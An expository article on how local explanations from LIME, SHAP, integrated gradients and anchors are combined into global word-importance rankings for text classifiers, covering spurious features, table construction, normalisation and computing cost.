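# Combining many single-prediction explanations into one measure of what a text classifier relies on

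## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole classifier

A text classifier is a program that takes a document and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as positive and negative for a film review, or toxic and harmless for a comment. Modern classifiers compute these probabilities from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters which words matter. Researchers have therefore developed methods, called explainers, that explain one prediction at a time by giving each word in the document a weight for its contribution to that prediction. These weights form a local explanation. Combining the local explanations of many documents gives each word a single number, its global importance score, and people read the resulting ranking as a list of what the classifier relies on in general. Whether that reading is correct depends first on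 what a single explanation contains.

Most explainers for text treat a document as a set of words. If the document has d distinct words, the explainer represents any shortened version of it as a list of d ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is missing. This list leaves out word order and repetition, but both may still matter to the classifier, which receives the actual text and can process it in any way, for example through embeddings (lists of numbers that encode a word's meaning). Explainers use the simpler representation because a person can understand "the word *hate* counted for this much" but couldn't interpret a weight on the 212th coordinate of an embedding.

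### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which many later papers extend or use as a baseline. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to send texts to the classifier and read the probabilities it returns, without access to its internals. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with a document, as follows.

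LIME first makes copies of the document with words deleted, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it draws a number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the document, with every value equally likely. It then picks s distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them, so if it picks "good" and "good" appears ten times, it deletes all ten. For example, "I hate this movie" might become "I hate movie" or "I this movie".

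The classifier then assigns each copy a probability for the label under study. (With more than two labels, LIME explains each label separately.)

Next, each copy gets a weight for its closeness to the original. In the standard software this depends only on the share of distinct words deleted:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

Here ν is the bandwidth, which sets how fast the weight falls as words are removed. The default of 0.25 gives a weight of about 0.98 to a copy missing a tenth of its words, 0.50 to one missing half, and 0.02 to one missing nine tenths. The "local" in LIME's name refers only to this heavier weighting of copies closer to the original text.

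Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the results. The model predicts the classifier's probability as a constant plus the sum of the weights of the words still present. LIME chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its copy's closeness. To keep the explanation readable, the 2016 method gives at most K words a nonzero weight, so every other word in the document gets a zero, including words with a small but real effect. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 in their simulations and K = 6 with human subjects.

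The last step is to read the weights, which are in units of probability. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post that accompanied the method, gives an example in which a classifier assigns a post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that label. Deleting both words lowers the probability to about 0.31, as expected from subtracting their weights.

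Theoretical results give decent grounds for trusting LIME on simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear classifier, LIME gives each word a weight close to its coefficient in the classifier times its value in the document. They also proved that, for small decision trees, LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the outcome. However, they knew of no principled way to choose LIME's bandwidth, and in one of their examples the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

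Deleting words also produces bad English. "The movie was bad" turns into "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond oddly to such fragments, which adds noise to the fit. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text instead. The paper tested this method on classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards, and scored each explainer by how well its weights picked out the words that human annotators had marked. LIME-LLM beat ordinary LIME by 34% on film-review sentences and by 135% on sentences with grammatical errors. However, annotators mark the words that ought to matter, so an explainer that correctly showed a classifier relying on the wrong words would score poorly.

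Each damaged copy also needs its own run of the classifier, so explaining 1,000 documents at the default setting takes five million runs. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) point out in *PLEX* that this requires a lot of computation when the classifier is itself a large language model.

### Other explainers

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought LIME and Shapley values, which come from game theory, together in one framework called SHAP. A word's Shapley value is its weight in the explanation. It is the average change in the classifier's output when the word is added to a subset of the other words, taken over all such subsets in fixed proportions. Unlike LIME's weights, the Shapley values in a document add up exactly to the difference between the classifier's output for that document and a baseline output.

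*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that requires access to the network's internals. It moves in a straight line from an empty input (for text, embeddings of all zeros) to the real one and accumulates how steeply the output changes with each input number along the way. These weights, too, add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs.

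*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of weights. The rule, called an anchor, is a small set of words. If those words stay in the text, the prediction stays the same with high probability (95% by default) when the other words change at random. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review whose anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". This anchor keeps the prediction positive 97% of the time and occurs in 12% of the reviews.

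Different explainers can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared a range of explainers on BERT and two older types of neural network, and found that their explanations varied and sometimes contradicted each other. Any global ranking built from such explanations therefore depends on which explainer is used.

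### Why one explanation is not enough

A local explanation covers only the words in its own document, which are a small fraction of the vocabulary. Explaining more documents would cover more words, but a word's weight in one document may not predict its weight in another, and that problem is harder to fix.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish local from global fidelity. An explanation has local fidelity if its linear formula matches the classifier's output on texts close to the one explained, and global fidelity if it matches on all texts. Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, just as a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point and be far off elsewhere. A word that matters a great deal across the collection may have no effect on the prediction for a particular document, and the reverse can also happen.

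The 2018 paper on anchors shows how an explanation of one prediction can mislead a reader about another. A neural network judged the sentiment of short sentences, and LIME explained two of its predictions. In one explanation, "not" had a positive influence, as expected in "This movie is not bad". In the other it had no such influence, so a reader who generalized from the first sentence to the second would have been wrong. Both explanations were accurate where they applied, but neither showed where it stopped applying, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues call unclear coverage. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) conclude in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that a local explanation gives no valid basis for a statement about even a quite similar document.

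The same gap appears outside text. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) defines the local relevance of a set of features as the probability that a random case gets the same label as the explained case, given that both have the same values for those features. Income alone may be enough to determine the decision for one loan applicant, but it may still have low relevance across all applicants if the decisions depend on how income combines with other features.

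Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, found that on many problems as few as five well-chosen local explanations, used together as a substitute for the model, reproduced its behaviour faithfully. But they chose those few from a large set, so the method still requires computing the large set.

### The "Posting" example

*Why Should I Trust You?* contains the best-known demonstration of what local explanations can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, to separate posts on Christianity from posts on atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the posts held out from training.

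In a LIME explanation, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" is part of the message header. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

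To measure how much this hurt accuracy on other text, the researchers gathered 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. The classifier scored 57.3% on these pages, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after removing many of the words that would not generalise, scored 69.0%. The second version had scored lower on the held-out newsgroup posts, at 88.6% against 94.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

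The 99% figure describes the training data, and a classifier could be trained on data with such a pattern without using it. Judging the classifier requires measuring its reliance on a feature, which is how much its output would change if that feature were different and the rest of the text stayed the same. The LIME explanation is evidence of reliance on "Posting" in one post, but it does not show how much the classifier relied on the word across the whole collection. "Posting" alone cannot account for the 94%, since 78% of the training posts did not contain it. The researchers noted that when they removed the headers, the classifier used the names of prolific posters instead. Presumably there were many such names, each in a small share of the posts.

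"Posting" is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Deciding what properly bears on the task is a judgement. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a review of how researchers use the word "spurious", found that the definitions mostly reflect what developers want from their systems, and that these demands often conflict. "Posting" would be a good clue for a program that only had to sort messages from these two newsgroups, headers included. It is spurious here because the intended task was to distinguish atheist from Christian writing.

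### Three questions for a global ranking

People bring at least three different questions to a ranking of words, and often do not say which one they mean.

A measure of what a classifier relies on can show which words move typical predictions, in which case both the size of a word's effect and the number of documents it occurs in should count. It can also show which words move a prediction strongly when they are present, however rarely that is. The two approaches can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose that, in a collection of 1,000 documents, one word occurs in 800 and shifts the probability by 0.01 each time, while another occurs in 10 and shifts it by 0.5. Summed over the collection, the common word has the larger effect, 8 compared with 5, but in a document that contains both, the rare word has fifty times the effect. The square-root-sum score that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed along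 with LIME, which is the square root of a word's summed absolute weights, would rank the common word first.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Explainable AI for Trees* when they used Shapley values to explain a model that predicted the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 medical measurements. A bar chart of average effects did not separate the size of an effect from the number of people it affected, and some measurements that ranked low were extremely important for a few individuals. They therefore plotted each person as a separate dot for each measurement. That works for 79 measurements, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, someone still needs a ranking to choose which words to plot.

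No calculation on the weights can determine which words ought not to matter. In the newsgroup classifier, a word like "church" could have exactly the same weights as "Posting", in the same number of documents, and every score computed from those weights would rank the two equally. Only a person who knows what the task is for can say that one of them is a problem. A ranking can help by putting "Posting" high enough for that person to see it, who can then check the suspicion with tests such as the one in *UNMASK* (2026), which measures whether a classifier still follows a cue in documents where the correct label contradicts it.

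## Building the table of explanation weights

The first step towards a global ranking is to collect the weights from many local explanations in an explanation table. In the form that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced, the table W has n rows, one for each explained document, and d′ columns, one for each distinct word in the collection. The cell in row i and column j holds the weight of word j in the explanation of document i. Here is an invented example with three film reviews, where positive numbers push towards the label "positive":

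| | great | not | plot | boring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0.31 | | 0.02 | |
| Review 2 | | 0.12 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Review 3 | 0.08 | −0.25 | | |

A blank means the review does not contain the word. Most cells in a real table are blank because each document uses only a small part of the vocabulary. Filling in the other cells requires a series of decisions, several of which can change which words rank highest.

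### Which documents and which labels

The documents in the rows determine what the ranking describes. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) used the test set, as van der Linden and colleagues had done. Test documents show how the classifier handles text it did not learn from, but they usually come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. In the newsgroup example, the column for "Posting" would be well filled in a table of held-out posts but nearly empty in a table of web pages, which have no message headers. Documents from actual use are better for predicting how the classifier will behave in use, and training documents are better for finding out what it learned. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) used training documents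 to list the words that a BERT classifier treated as signs of a toxic Wikipedia comment.

If explaining every document takes too much computation, explaining a random sample instead roughly keeps the collection's proportions, but the sample may include few examples of a rare class. Only about 10% of those Wikipedia comments are toxic, so a random thousand would contain about a hundred toxic ones. Deliberately choosing a subset gives more detail on one question, but the resulting ranking holds only for that subset. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews that their classifier had judged negative and, separately, all 487 test comments containing the word "gay".

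Each explanation also concerns one label. With two labels, a LIME weight has the same size whichever label is explained. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME is linear in the classifier, meaning that the weights for the sum of two functions are the sums of the weights for each. Since the two labels' probabilities always add up to 1, a word's weight for one label is minus its weight for the other.

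With three or more labels, explaining only the predicted one gives a single row per document, but each column mixes weights for different labels. In a news classifier, the column for "bank" would mix weights for business with weights for world news. Explaining every label gives a separate table for each. LIME can do this without extra runs of the classifier, which returns all the probabilities at once, but explainers that use gradients (how steeply the output changes with the input) need a separate calculation per label. Mor and colleagues explained only the predicted label but kept a separate ranking for each one.

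### What counts as a column

Before a classifier like BERT reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts less common words into pieces, and many explainers give each piece its own weight. Ebert and colleagues kept the pieces apart, so the insult "moron" appears in their results as "mor". The markers that BERT adds at the start and end of every text also got some of the largest weights and had to be removed from the lists by hand. But pieces can be informative. Their classifier labeled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, and similar comments in the training set suggested that it did so because "ck" was often the end of a swear word that the writer had broken up.

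Whole words are usually better than pieces in a ranking that people will read. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that reports weights for whole words by default, because pieces can be difficult to interpret. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) adds up the weights of a word's pieces, and divides the weight of a piece that straddles two words between them by number of characters. If a word covers characters 2 to 5 of the text, and the pieces cover 2 to 3 and 4 to 6, the word gets all of the first piece's weight and two thirds of the second's. Summing preserves the total, which suits Shapley values and integrated gradients because their totals have a meaning. But if an explainer gives only positive weights, summing favours words that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces.

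LIME avoids the problem by deleting whole words before tokenization. Deleting a word may still affect the pieces, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) lists this effect as an open question.

Lai and colleagues also converted all text to lower case, so "Terrible" at the start of a sentence shares a column with "terrible" in the middle. The "uncased" version of BERT makes the same conversion itself, so merging the columns loses no information for that model. Other classifiers distinguish capitals from lower case. If one of them relied heavily on "TERRIBLE" and not at all on "terrible", a merged column would make it appear to rely moderately on both.

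A word that occurs several times in a document needs a single weight in the table. LIME already gives one weight to all the occurrences jointly. Other explainers weight each occurrence separately, and there is no agreed way to combine these weights. Ebert and colleagues kept the weight with the largest absolute value, while Lai and colleagues, working with an older type of network, took the average. Suppose a word has weights of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01. The sum is 0.22, the largest is 0.20 and the average is 0.07. The sum measures how much the word contributed in total, and the largest weight shows whether it mattered anywhere in the document. The average is harder to justify because it lowers a word's score for also appearing where it contributed little.

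Explaining single words also misses the meaning of phrases. *CafGa* (2025), which presents an interactive explanation tool, gives the example "made it worth it", whose meaning doesn't come from any one word. The tool lets users explain sentences, paragraphs or spans they choose, which also reduces the computation needed for long texts. This works for one document, but a column in an explanation table is useful only if its unit recurs across documents, and few sentences do. Short phrases recur more often. At least 12% of the film reviews that Ebert and colleagues studied contained a rating such as "4 / 10". A column for ratings would have captured these directly, but their table split them into separate columns for the digits and the slash.

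Synonyms and inflected forms similarly divide a word's importance. One of Mor and colleagues' top-ten lists, for a classifier that detected spam among toy reviews, contains "love", "loves" and "loved", so one verb takes up three of the ten places. If a classifier relies on praise in general, twenty words of praise may each get a modest score, while one odd word whose importance is all in a single column ranks above them all.

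Merging synonyms is risky because the classifier may not treat them alike. Mor and colleagues added the sentence "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" to every toy review with the opposite label, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 32%. When they replaced "disappointed" with "unsatisfied", it fell by 2%. A merged column would have hidden that difference. It seems safer to give each word its own column and add up related words afterwards, as a second ranking.

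### What goes into a cell

*Why Should I Trust You?* fills the table with absolute weights. In the example above, the weights for "not" are 0.12 and −0.25, which add up to −0.13 with their signs and 0.37 without them. The second total better reflects that the word affected both predictions. But absolute weights lose the direction of the effect, and they stop errors from cancelling out. If a word has no effect and its estimated weights come out by chance as 0.01 and −0.01, its total is 0.02 instead of 0. It makes sense to store the signed weights, since the absolute weights can always be computed from them later.

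Lopardo and colleagues point out that some popular explainers, including those that use the length of the gradient for each word, give only non-negative weights. Ebert and colleagues used such a method, so their tables show that a word mattered but not which label it favoured.

The weights can be measured in probabilities or in logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. Interpreto uses logits by default because the conversion makes each label's probability depend on every label's logit. A word that raises only the logit for "business" also lowers the probability of "sport", so it gets a weight in a probability-based explanation of "sport". But if weights are measured in logits, a word that raises all the logits equally gets a large weight for every label, even though it doesn't change any probability. With two labels, using the difference between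 the logits avoids both problems. This difference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

LIME limits each explanation to K nonzero weights to keep it readable. Nobody reads an explanation table row by row, so that reason no longer applies, and the limit treats documents of different lengths unequally. The film-review sentences that Lai and colleagues used averaged 20 words, and their Yelp reviews averaged 135. With K = 10, half of the words in a typical sentence would keep their weights, but only about 7% of those in a typical review would.

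The limit K also means that a word can lack a weight for two reasons. In the example table, "plot" has a 0 in Review 2, because the limit cut it, and a blank in Review 3, because the word is absent. Software that stores both as 0 loses this distinction, which matters for any score that divides by a number of documents. Suppose a word occurs in 100 documents, with a weight of 0.2 in 5 of them and 0.01 in the other 95. Its average weight is about 0.02. If K cuts the 95 small weights and the software treats the word as absent from those documents, the average becomes 0.2, about ten times too high. If the software counts the cut weights as zeros, the average is 0.01, about half the true value.

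Limiting the table to the largest weights can help, since many of the small ones are noise. Ebert and colleagues compared tables that kept only the five largest weights per document with tables that kept them all. Most of their experiments gave similar results either way, but the five-weight tables worked better for finding documents that the classifier had treated alike, because the many small weights in the full tables obscured the few large ones. It is still better to compute all the weights first, since a user can drop the small ones from a full table at any time.

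### Comparing weights across documents

Adding up a column assumes that a weight of 0.1 means the same in every row. It often does not.

Short documents contribute most to the column totals, because LIME gives their words larger weights. For a linear classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. TF-IDF rises with the word's frequency in the document and its rarity in the collection, and the version they analyse scales the values so that their squares add up to 1 in each document. If all the distinct words in a document have equal values, each value is 0.2 when there are 25 words and 0.05 when there are 400, so a word with the same coefficient gets four times the weight in the shorter document. This difference is accurate, since deleting one word from the longer document does change the output less. Mor and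 colleagues met the same effect with anchors. Longer documents gave fewer anchors and less meaningful results, so they restricted their data to documents of at most 200 characters.

The classifier's confidence also affects weights measured in probability. Suppose a word adds 1 to the log-odds of a label wherever it occurs. If the classifier gives a document a probability of 0.60 for that label, deleting the word lowers the probability to 0.36, a drop of 0.24. If the probability is 0.99, deleting the word lowers it to 0.97, a drop of less than 0.02. Measured in probability, the word appears to matter about fifteen times as much in the first document, although its effect on the log-odds is the same in both. Modern classifiers are often very confident, so a table of probability weights may mostly reflect the minority of documents near the borderline. That is reasonable for learning what tips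 close decisions, but log-odds are the better unit for most other purposes.

Log-odds do not give the rows equal weight, though. A confident prediction's output is further from the baseline on this scale, so the Shapley values or integrated gradients in its row usually have a larger total, and the row now contributes more to the column totals.

Ebert and colleagues addressed this problem by scaling each row to unit length, which means dividing every weight by the square root of the sum of the squared weights in that row. A row with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 becomes 0.8 and 0.6, and so does a row with weights of 0.04 and 0.03. If no word in a document has much effect on the classifier, the row contains mostly noise, and scaling gives this noise as much influence as the real effects in other rows. Document length also still affects the weights, because the squared weights in every scaled row sum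 to 1, and a long document divides that sum among more words. Scaling suits Ebert and colleagues' main purpose, which was to group documents by their pattern of weights, but it discards the size of the effects, which a measure of reliance needs. An alternative is to leave the rows unscaled and compute the ranking separately for short and long documents, and for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, to see whether the same words come first.

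### How much the explainer matters

The choice of explainer probably affects the table more than anything discussed so far. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explainers to a news topic classifier built on an LSTM, a type of network common before BERT. They compared the eleven highest-weighted words in each explanation, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both explanations.

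That measure is strict. If two lists are identical except for one extra word at the top of the second, every other word moves down a place and the agreement drops to zero. The correlation between full rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is less strict. It was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other explainers, and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and the others. The disagreement was probably not caused by too few samples, since the researchers used either enough for the explanations to stabilize or far more than earlier work had recommended. The explainers disagreed more on text than on tabular data, where the classifiers had only 7 or 20 features.

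Lai and colleagues also found low overlap, which generally shrank as documents got longer. In one example, BERT classified the sentiment of a restaurant review. They listed the ten most important words according to LIME and the ten most important according to BERT's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others inside the network. The two lists shared only the word "enough".

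Attention weights are a poor choice for the table. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for what several explainers compute on a small network with a single attention layer. Attention weights are never negative and leave out the network's later steps, so a word can have a large attention weight even if a later step cancels its effect. LIME and gradient methods include the later steps but compute different quantities from each other, so some disagreement between explainers is not error. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of 25 data scientists said that the values from different explainers are not directly comparable, which is a good reason never to mix explainers within one table.

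Some of the disagreement, however, is bias. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 items, such as random strings of full stops and commas. They assigned the labels at random, so there was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance level. An unbiased explainer should pick each position and each symbol as the most important about equally often. On ModernBERT, however, the simplest gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Part of such a bias may come from the classifier, which can acquire arbitrary patterns in training. But the explainers showed different biases on the same classifiers, so at least some of them added their own. In an explanation table, such a bias inflates the same columns in row after row,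 and explaining more documents does not average it away.

Several explainers may agree on which words matter because they share a bias. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compared explainers' rankings on text, questions whether agreement is a sign of quality. Kamp and colleagues offer some evidence that it is, since the explainer that differed most from the rest was also the most biased, on both artificial and real text. Low agreement therefore seems useful as a warning of bias, but checking agreement cannot replace a test against the classifier itself.

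LIME has the most theory behind it for text. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the number of damaged copies grows, LIME's weights converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the document and the settings. When the bandwidth is large, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the classifier's average output on copies that keep the word minus its average output on copies that keep a typical other word, which is close to what most people want a weight to mean.

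The guarantee holds only for a very large number of copies. The number required by the proof grows at least with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so a document with twice as many distinct words needs at least 512 times as many copies. It also includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth, so the theorem doesn't cover the default 5,000 copies. In practice LIME does much better than the bound. In experiments on reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words, 100 runs at the default settings came out close to the predicted values. The proof also leaves out the selection of K words, which is another reason to skip that step.

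The choice of replacement for deleted words can also alter the whole table. Many versions of LIME use a marker for an unknown word, and Lopardo and colleagues showed that the weight then measures the difference between the word's contribution and the marker's. If the marker contributes as much to the output as the word did, the word gets a weight near zero. Every row should therefore use the same replacement.

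### Computing cost

A table requires thousands of explanations, so building one is slow even with a fast explainer. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports that LIME took under 3 seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest on a laptop, or up to eight hours for 10,000 documents. Anchors take longer because the software uses a language model to fill in the words it changes. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the published anchors software on 10,000 documents. Improving the code cut this to a little over an hour, and they then made the calculation up to 30 times faster by changing the method.

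The main idea is that a user who only wants the top 20 words does not need the whole table. The program goes through the documents one by one, starting with the most confident predictions, and keeps a list of the 20 highest-scoring words so far. The user can stop at any point and take the current list.

The running list also lets the program skip some tests. Before testing whether a word is an anchor, the program computes the highest score the word could still reach by assuming it will be an anchor everywhere it occurs in the remaining documents. Suppose the score is a count, the 20th word on the list has been an anchor 40 times, and another word has been an anchor 12 times and occurs 15 more times. The second word can reach 27 at most, so the program drops it. This filter cut the running time by 30% to 40%. If the score is an average, the filter can drop a word that belongs on the final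 list, because the scores of words now on the list may fall later. This cannot happen with counts, which never fall.

The other savings come from accepting rougher individual explanations, on the grounds that errors partly even out over many documents:

- The language model chooses each replacement word from its 50 best suggestions instead of 500. This was faster and consistently improved the results.
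- The program demands less statistical confidence before it accepts a word as an anchor, and so draws fewer samples. This also improved both speed and quality in nearly all cases.
- A word that has often been an anchor before faces a lower threshold the next time. This harmed quality the most, perhaps because it gives an advantage to words that are already ahead.

Mor and colleagues also left out very common words such as "the" and words that occurred fewer than five times. The second filter saves a lot of time and barely changes the top of the list, but it removes rare features before anyone sees them. About 80% of the top 20 words stayed the same after the speed-ups. The researchers judged quality by deleting the top words and measuring the fall in probability, and they describe the overall loss in quality as very mild. The classifier in these experiments was DeBERTa, a successor of BERT.

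The running list and the filter would work with other explainers too, but every step takes more computation with large language models. Interpreto typically uses 10 to 100 model runs or 5 to 20 gradient calculations per explanation, compared with LIME's default of 5,000 runs. At 10 to 100 runs each, 10,000 documents still require 100,000 to a million runs, and using so few copies of each document makes the sampled weights noisier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as requiring too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

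A language model used as a classifier writes its answer as text, so the table could hold weights that explain either the logit of one answer word or the probability of the whole answer. If the prompt includes worked examples, some of the credit for a prediction may belong to them rather than to the document. Those examples are the same in every row, so if their words had their own columns, those words would be at the top of almost any ranking that scores words higher for recurring.

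## Adding up each column, and why recurring words score higher

Once the explanation table is complete, the obvious way to get one number per word is to add up the word's column. *Why Should I Trust You?* does this with absolute weights and then takes the square root. The score of word j is

I_j = √( |W_1j| + |W_2j| + … + |W_nj| )

where W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of document i, n is the number of explained documents, and a blank cell counts as zero. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a word that helps to explain many documents to score higher than a word that helps to explain few. They proposed the formula only for text, where the same word turns up in many documents. A patch of one photograph has no exact counterpart in another, so they left open how to score image regions.

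A made-up example will help to show how the score behaves. Suppose someone has explained 1,000 film reviews with LIME, with the weights in units of probability, and six of the columns look like this:

| Word | Reviews containing it | Mean absolute weight | Column sum | Square-root-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 4.47 |
| awful | 60 | 0.30 | 18 | 4.24 |
| the | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 3.00 |
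| Spielberg | 20 | 0.15 | 3 | 1.73 |
| (code word) | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| lollies | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

"Funny" pushes towards "positive" in half of the reviews that contain it and towards "negative" in the other half. The code word is a meaningless string that somebody planted in the training data, and it decides the prediction wherever it occurs. The classifier doesn't respond to "lollies" at all, and the word's large weight comes from noise in a single explanation.

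### Frequency times strength

Each column sum in the example is the number of reviews containing the word multiplied by the word's mean absolute weight in those reviews. So doubling the number of reviews that contain a word raises its column sum as much as doubling its weight in each of them.

Frequency usually matters more than strength because it varies more. In the example, the counts differ by a factor of up to 900 and the mean weights by a factor of up to 90. Also, a probability can't change by more than 1, so a word that occurs in two reviews can't have a column sum much above 2. "The" exceeds that limit with a mean weight of only 0.0023.

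Log-odds have no such ceiling, but using them helps only a little. A shift in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is 4.4 in log-odds, and a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.8. If those are typical shifts for the code word and for "funny", switching to log-odds raises the code word's effect per review from 4 times that of "funny" to about 5.4 times. "Funny" still has a much higher total because it occurs in fifty times as many reviews.

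With anchors as the explainer, each cell holds a 1 if the word is an anchor in that document and a 0 if it isn't. The cells therefore don't record strength, and the score becomes the square root of a count. Mor and colleagues point out that common words then rank high if the explainer occasionally marks them as anchors by accident. If it does so for "the" in 3% of the 900 reviews, "the" gets a count of 27, while the code word can't get more than 2.

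Such accidents are expected. If the classifier is so confident about a document that random changes rarely alter its prediction, every word in the document, including "the", passes the test for an anchor.

The square root doesn't change the ranking, because a larger sum always has a larger root, so anyone who only needs a ranking can leave it out. But it shrinks the gaps between words. "Funny" has 22 times the column sum of "lollies" but only 4.7 times the score, so a bar chart of the scores would make the lowest-ranked words look more important than they are. The root changes a result only when someone adds the scores of several words, as in the pick step described below.

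### The case for counting recurrence

The main argument for scoring recurring words higher is that the column sum then measures a word's total effect. If the weights are accurate, "awful" moved the predictions by 18 in all, an average of 0.018 per review across the whole collection, while the code word moved them by an average of 0.0016. Someone who wants to know what drives the classifier's output on reviews like these should look at "awful" first.

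Dividing every column sum by 1,000 leaves the order of the words unchanged, so the mean absolute weight over all documents gives the same ranking as the square-root-sum score. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses this mean to rank the parts of a time series instead of words, and describes it as finding the most active features whatever their sign. It also tries averaging the signed weights and then taking the absolute value, which plays down features that push in both directions. The difference is largest for a word like "funny". Its absolute weights add up to 20, but if the positive and negative weights cancel out, its signed weights add up to 0, and it drops from first place to last. The absolute version seems better for measuring reliance, because changing the word would change the output in all 100 reviews. The signed version measures only whether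 the word favours one label overall.

Counting recurrence also limits the effect of a single bad explanation. "Lollies" has the lowest score of the six words because one mistaken weight of 0.90 adds only 0.90 to its column. The average score, which divides the column sum by the number of documents where the word has a weight, would rank "lollies" first.

This protection works against a single large error, but not against small errors spread over many reviews. Absolute weights can't cancel out, so a word in 900 reviews accumulates 900 small errors. Suppose the classifier ignores "the" and LIME's sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.0125. If the noise is normally distributed, the mean absolute weight is about 0.01, and the column sum is about 9. Noise alone could therefore explain why "the" ranks third in the example.

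The signed weights give a partial check. With noise of that size, the 900 signed weights for "the" would typically add up to within about 0.4 of zero. A signed sum near zero alongside an absolute sum of 9 is a reason to suspect noise, but not proof, since "funny" shows the same pattern for a different reason. The two words differ in the size of their individual weights. A weight of 0.20, as for "funny", is sixteen times the noise level, while the weights for "the" average 0.01 in absolute value, which is below it.

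Limiting each explanation to its K largest weights, as the 2016 method does, removes much of this accumulated noise. With K = 10, "the" would seldom be among the ten words kept. If it were kept in 50 reviews, where its weight happened to reach 0.03, its column sum would fall from 9 to 1.5, below that of "Spielberg". But words with a weak but real effect lose most of their score in the same way.

The last argument is that people will read only a short list of words or a handful of explained documents. A word that affects 60 predictions helps them understand more of the classifier's behavior than the code word, which affects two. That is a good reason to show "awful" early to a reader who wants a general picture. The argument doesn't hold for an auditor who suspects that somebody has tampered with the training data, because the code word is then the one thing worth finding, and its score is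 just above the noise.

### Two assumptions behind the score

Van der Linden and colleagues named two assumptions that the square-root-sum score makes. One is that a word with larger weights affects predictions more than a word with smaller weights, even when the weights come from different documents. They found this reasonable within one explanation but less certain between explanations, because the size of the weights depends on how many words the explanation includes and on the predicted probability.

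Mardaoui and Garreau found a formula for LIME's weights on a linear classifier. Under this formula, adding up a word's column gives about 1.36 times the size of the word's coefficient times its total TF-IDF across the collection. The score therefore reflects both the coefficient, which is the classifier's own measure of the word, and how much of the word the collection contains.

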